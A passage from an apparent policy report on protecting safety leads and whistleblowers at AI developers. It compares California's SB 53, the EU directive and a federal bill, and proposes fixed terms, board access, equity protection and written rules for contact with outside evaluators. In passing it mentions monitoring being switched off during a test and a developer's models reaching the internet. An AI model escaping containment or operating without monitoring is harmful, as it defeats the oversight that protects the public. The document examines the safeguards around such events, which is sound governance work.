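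Staying and speaking openly is more informative. Hubinger kept his post while saying publicly that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, which suggests that the company tolerates at least this kind of public criticism. He also wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", and his criticism gives readers more reason to take that seriously.

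## Which protections would make a safety lead's statement more reliable?

A safety lead who considers only her own interests will refuse to sign a false statement if she expects to lose more from being exposed than from refusing. Protections can work by making exposure more likely or by reducing what she would lose by refusing. A third kind gives her better access to the facts, which helps an honest lead avoid signing a false statement unknowingly. Whistleblower laws mainly reduce her losses from refusing, but often only after she has lost her job and gone to court. Changes to the role itself could protect her sooner.

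### California's protection for safety staff

SB 53 gives special protection to a "covered employee", defined in FindLaw's text of the law as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety lead clearly qualifies, but who else does is less certain. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, a court could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people who handle catastrophic risks.

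A developer may not retaliate against covered employees for disclosing that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53's rules on disclosure. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they disclose, and they can disclose it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate.

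California's general whistleblower law protects all employees who report a legal violation to a public authority. Because SB 53 prohibits false safety statements, the law now protects any engineer who reports one to the attorney general. It also covers employees who refuse to take part in breaking a statute, so a lead who won't sign a statement that SB 53 prohibits has some protection even if she doesn't report it.

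Large developers must also provide an internal channel that covered employees can use to make reports anonymously. The company must update the person who made a report every month. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone the report accuses. Staff can also go straight to the safety lead if she has authority to investigate, which gives her a better chance of hearing bad news before she signs the statement.

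Protecting a lead's colleagues may do more to keep her honest than protecting the lead herself. Suppose five colleagues know that a statement is false, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 10%. If better protection raises each colleague's chance to 10%, the chance that at least one reports it rises to about 41%. That is just above the 40% chance of exposure beyond which a lead who felt no guilt refused to sign in the earlier example.

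An employee who sues under SB 53 need only show that her disclosure contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from speaking up. But the state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which LawAI calls meagre for companies of this size.

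A lawsuit still leaves the lead with much of the risk. If refusing to sign would cost her $2 million and she has a 40% chance of recovering it in court, her expected loss is $1.2 million. She would then refuse only if the chance of exposure were above 24%, which is lower than the 40% threshold without a lawsuit but still high.

The motive for a dismissal is also hard to prove. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the accusation, and outsiders can't tell which account is right.

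### The EU's rules and its reporting tool

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects contractors, shareholders and former staff as well as employees. It also covers relatives who might suffer retaliation at work, which SB 53 does not. That gap matters in the San Francisco area, where, as LawAI points out, both spouses often work in AI. The directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

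Since August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously and in any official EU language, and officials can ask follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox without learning the reporter's identity.

A safety lead in San Francisco can use the tool too, but European law may not be able to protect her job there, and SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators among the recipients of protected disclosures. She would probably be safer reporting to the California attorney general, even though the Commission has stronger powers to investigate.

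### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would be the first federal law written to protect AI workers who report dangers. Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to committee, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

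The defence bill has also stalled. A Senate vote to begin debating it failed in July (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*), and in November lawmakers were still proposing additions to the final version (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If Congress doesn't pass the whistleblower protections before its term ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

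Grassley's bill would protect employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. Someone who won a retaliation case could get their job back and double back pay. Companies could not use contracts to force such disputes into private arbitration.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find several weaknesses. The bill covers a danger only if the company failed "to appropriately respond", so an employer could point to almost any response as a defence. It also doesn't explicitly protect people who refuse unlawful orders, such as a safety lead who won't sign a false statement. They want courts to presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer proves otherwise.

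### Who and what the laws leave out

| | California | European Union | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Staff of outside evaluators | No | Probably, if the evaluator has a contract with the developer | Not against the developer |
| Danger from lawful conduct | Only catastrophic risk, and only for covered employees | Only if it also breaches EU law | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately |
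| Telling a private evaluator | No | No | No |
| Telling the public | No | In limited cases, such as imminent danger | No |

Frontier developers often use contractors to attack their models and run safety tests. Early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, but the final law does not, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. Whistleblowers have lost cases because of narrow definitions before. Gitau and colleagues recount a complaint by two US senators that officials had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the person worked for a subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010.

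California protects reports of lawful but dangerous conduct only if the danger meets SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. LawAI contrasts this with New York's general whistleblower law, which covers a serious danger to even one person. An engineer who saw OpenAI's models reach the internet in May 2026 might have been alarmed but unable to show that it could lead to a disaster on that scale. The EU's protections focus on breaches of the law, but a company that ignores a serious danger may be committing one, because the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks.

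None of the three protects an employee who speaks to a private evaluator. An engineer who tells the attorney general that monitoring was switched off during a test may have legal protection, but she probably has none if she tells METR, whose staff are more likely to understand what that means. The federal bill would also leave METR's staff unprotected if a developer ended their access because they had reported it. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement with its developer. That would protect evaluators who speak to the government, but employees who speak to evaluators would need separate protection.

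### Do employees trust their company's own procedures?

Most people try to solve a problem inside their company first. About three-quarters of those who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had already raised their concerns internally. But when a coalition of whistleblowing and AI organisations launched a campaign on the subject in July 2025, only one of the six AI companies it targeted had published its whistleblowing policy: OpenAI, which did so after criticism of its exit agreements. None of the major AI companies published figures on how well its whistleblowing system worked.

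Whistleblowing campaigners interviewed current and former employees, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their company's procedures. One felt uncomfortable even asking about them. Another expected a report to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". People who talk to such campaigners may be more suspicious than their colleagues, and the interviews took place before SB 53 required an anonymous channel. But the fear of subtle consequences resembles the problem at Boeing, where the risk came partly from ordinary pay reviews.

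SB 53 does not require companies to publish their whistleblowing policies or the number of reports they receive. Publishing this information would help job candidates compare companies. A company could also publish each year how many reports led to a change and how many of the people who made them still worked there a year later. A low number of reports can mean either that a company has few problems or that employees don't trust the reporting channel.

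### A fixed term and removal only for stated cause

A company can threaten a safety lead much less easily if it cannot quickly remove her. EU institutions appoint data protection officers to check how they handle personal information. Each officer serves a term of three to five years, and the institution can dismiss her early only with the consent of the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent regulator. Similar limits can work for private companies. In Germany, a company that is legally required to have a data protection officer can generally dismiss her only for a serious reason, and the EU's Court of Justice accepted that rule in 2022.

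For a safety lead, a single four-year term would probably work better than a renewable one, because a lead who hopes for a second term has reason to please the company as the first one ends. Four years is also far longer than any of OpenAI's three heads of preparedness spent in the post. There is little evidence on whether fixed terms make data protection officers more candid. A company can sideline a lead without dismissing her, so her contract should guarantee access to test results and incident records for the whole term and treat the loss of that access as a removal.

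The best precedent for requiring a company to explain a safety lead's removal is the US rule on changes of auditor. A public company must report its auditor's resignation or dismissal within four business days and disclose any significant disagreement over accounting or the audit in roughly the previous two years. It must also ask the departing auditor for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's account, and file that letter publicly.

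Investors seem to learn from these reports. *The Market Effects of Auditor Resignations* (Wells and Loudder, 1997) found that share prices fell when an auditor resigned. That finding does not show that the rule makes auditors more willing to object. Companies seldom report a disagreement, perhaps because disagreements are rare or because both sides prefer to part quietly.

A similar rule for AI would require a developer to tell its regulator within four days that its safety lead had left or moved, and why. The lead would give her own account in a separate letter. Under this rule, regulators would have learned within four days that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had left OpenAI's preparedness role, instead of learning it from LinkedIn three weeks later. If the reasons are personal or sensitive, the regulator could keep them confidential and publish only whether the two accounts agree.

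### Access to directors and auditors

US mutual funds have had to protect their chief compliance officers since 2004. A majority of the fund's independent directors must approve the officer's appointment, pay and removal. At least once a year, the officer reports to the board in writing and meets the independent directors without management. A safety lead with the same terms could tell directors about a problem that the chief executive had decided to ignore. She would also risk less by doing so, because the chief executive could not cut her pay without the independent directors' approval.

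Some evidence from banking supports having a safety lead report directly to the board. In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that during the 2007–2008 crisis, share prices fell less at banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board than at those whose officer reported to the chief executive. Better-run banks may have been more likely to choose that structure, so it may not have caused the whole difference. Direct reporting also helps less if the directors themselves depend on the chief executive.

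Private meetings with auditors make a false statement more likely to be exposed. The New York Stock Exchange requires a listed company's audit committee to meet separately with the outside auditor, the internal auditors and management. A developer's auditor could meet the safety lead alone every quarter and always ask whether the company had refused a correction she wanted or withheld records she had asked for. If they met only when she requested it, her managers would take a request as a sign that something was wrong. The auditor should also meet several of her colleagues on the same terms, since she may herself have signed something false.

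### Equity that survives a principled resignation

In the earlier example, refusing to sign would cost the lead $2 million, of which $1.5 million was unvested equity. If she could keep the equity, she would refuse whenever the chance of exposure was above 10%, instead of 40%. If private meetings with auditors raised the chance to 30% but she could still lose the equity, she would sign. With both protections she would refuse, because the 30% chance would be above her 10% threshold.

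Many senior executives already have a version of this protection. Their contracts let them resign for "good reason", such as a large cut in their pay or duties, and receive some or all of the benefits they would get if the company dismissed them without cause. These often include faster vesting of shares. They usually have to give written notice first, and the company then has a set time, often 30 days, to fix the problem.

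A safety lead's contract could add two more reasons that would let her resign and keep her shares. One is that the company asked her to sign a statement after she had told it in writing that the statement was false. The other is that the company released a statement under her name without her approval. An arbitrator would decide whether her reason was genuine, because otherwise a lead who wanted to leave anyway could invent a dispute to keep millions of dollars of shares. The contract should also fix the shares' cash value as of the day she objects, because a public dispute could lower the share price and she would lose money for objecting.

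There appears to be no research on whether good-reason clauses make executives more candid, but money seems to affect whether employees report fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where they can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged that they were fired, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

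The law might not protect a lead who has no such clause. Gitau and colleagues describe the case law on unvested equity as unsettled, and Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to say explicitly that taking back equity counts as retaliation.

### A right to publish dissent

A lead who can disagree publicly without resigning keeps her influence over the next release. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can file a "differing professional opinion" if they think the agency has made a safety mistake. A panel examines it, a senior official decides, and the employee can ask the agency to publish the file. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the process to argue that the plant should stop operating until its owner had properly assessed an earthquake risk. The agency rejected his argument in 2014, but the public can read both sides.

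Each system card could include a short section where the safety lead either says she agrees with its conclusions or explains where she doesn't. She would send any details that could help an attacker to the regulator instead. If she disagrees and the company releases the model anyway, readers learn that an informed person inside the company objected. Her agreement also becomes more informative, because readers know she could have disagreed safely. But the section would quickly become worthless if companies could edit what she wrote or if every lead who used it to disagree left within a few months.

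### What developers fear

Developers have reasonable objections to letting staff speak without limits. A few sentences about a training method could save a competitor months of work, and an employee may not know which details are valuable. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues for stronger protection but accepts that legislators must balance disclosure against companies' legitimate interest in trade secrets.

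Governments also want developers to control their employees more tightly. A Senate bill introduced in September 2026, S. 5601, would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff, limit access and prevent the theft of model weights, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*. A company that could never investigate contacts with outsiders would probably tell its safety lead less, because a spy could pose as a worried safety researcher.

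Some employees would misuse these protections. Someone who expects to be dismissed for poor work could file a safety report first, and a 90-day presumption of retaliation would make this more tempting. A lead with a fixed term might also prove bad at the job. Companies therefore must be able to remove people for misconduct or incompetence, provided they state the reason and somebody independent can check it. SB 53 lets a company discipline an employee for unrelated conduct even while a court order protects that employee.

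The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. It doesn't protect an employee who shares the same secret with a private evaluator, so developers and evaluators have to agree on their own rule for that.

### A written rule on contact with evaluators

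OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 show why the rule should be in writing. According to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, the company accused the three researchers of acting "outside established company procedures", which they dispute. A clear rule would give an independent person something to compare with the messages they sent. It could work as follows:

- **Who may talk.** Any employee may speak privately to evaluators who have signed a confidentiality agreement with the company. Nobody needs a manager's approval or has to appear on a list.
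- **What they may discuss.** Staff may discuss tests, incidents, monitoring, safeguards and whether the company's safety statements are accurate. A short list of exclusions covers model weights, passwords, customer data, and specified details of architecture and training methods. If an evaluator needs something on that list, the company decides whether to provide it, and the evaluator can report a refusal.
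- **How they communicate.** Written conversations take place on an approved encrypted system, without disappearing messages. An outside law firm keeps sealed copies. The company can ask an independent director to open particular messages if it has specific evidence of a leak, but it cannot search them to find out who has been critical.
- **What happens in doubtful cases.** An employee can ask a named lawyer whether a subject is allowed and get a written answer within two working days. The company cannot punish someone for following that answer.
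- **How the company disciplines people.** Before dismissing anyone over contact with an evaluator, the company tells them in writing what they disclosed, to whom and when. An independent director reviews the evidence. For an honest first mistake outside the list of exclusions, the penalty is a warning.

The company could still dismiss someone who leaked a model's design, and would not have to publish the design to justify the decision. Employees would know in advance that the rule allowed them to tell an evaluator that a test had failed. The evaluator could also publish how many staff the company had disciplined each year for talking to evaluators, without naming them.

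The sealed copies are the hardest part for both sides to accept. Some employees won't trust any record that could identify them, so they also need a way to speak to evaluators in person, with no record kept. The company would risk leaks of confidential information in those conversations, but it already takes the same risk whenever employees talk privately with friends at rival laboratories.

Developers could adopt the rule now by adding it to their contracts with evaluators, and regulators could later make it binding. The Securities and Exchange Commission already has a similar rule for contact with its own staff. Rule 21F-17 prohibits companies from impeding people who want to report possible violations to the agency, including through confidentiality agreements. In 2023 the investment firm D. E. Shaw agreed to pay $10 million over employee agreements that the agency said violated Rule 21F-17.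 A similar regulation covering approved AI evaluators would legally protect engineers who speak to the outsiders most likely to understand what they say.
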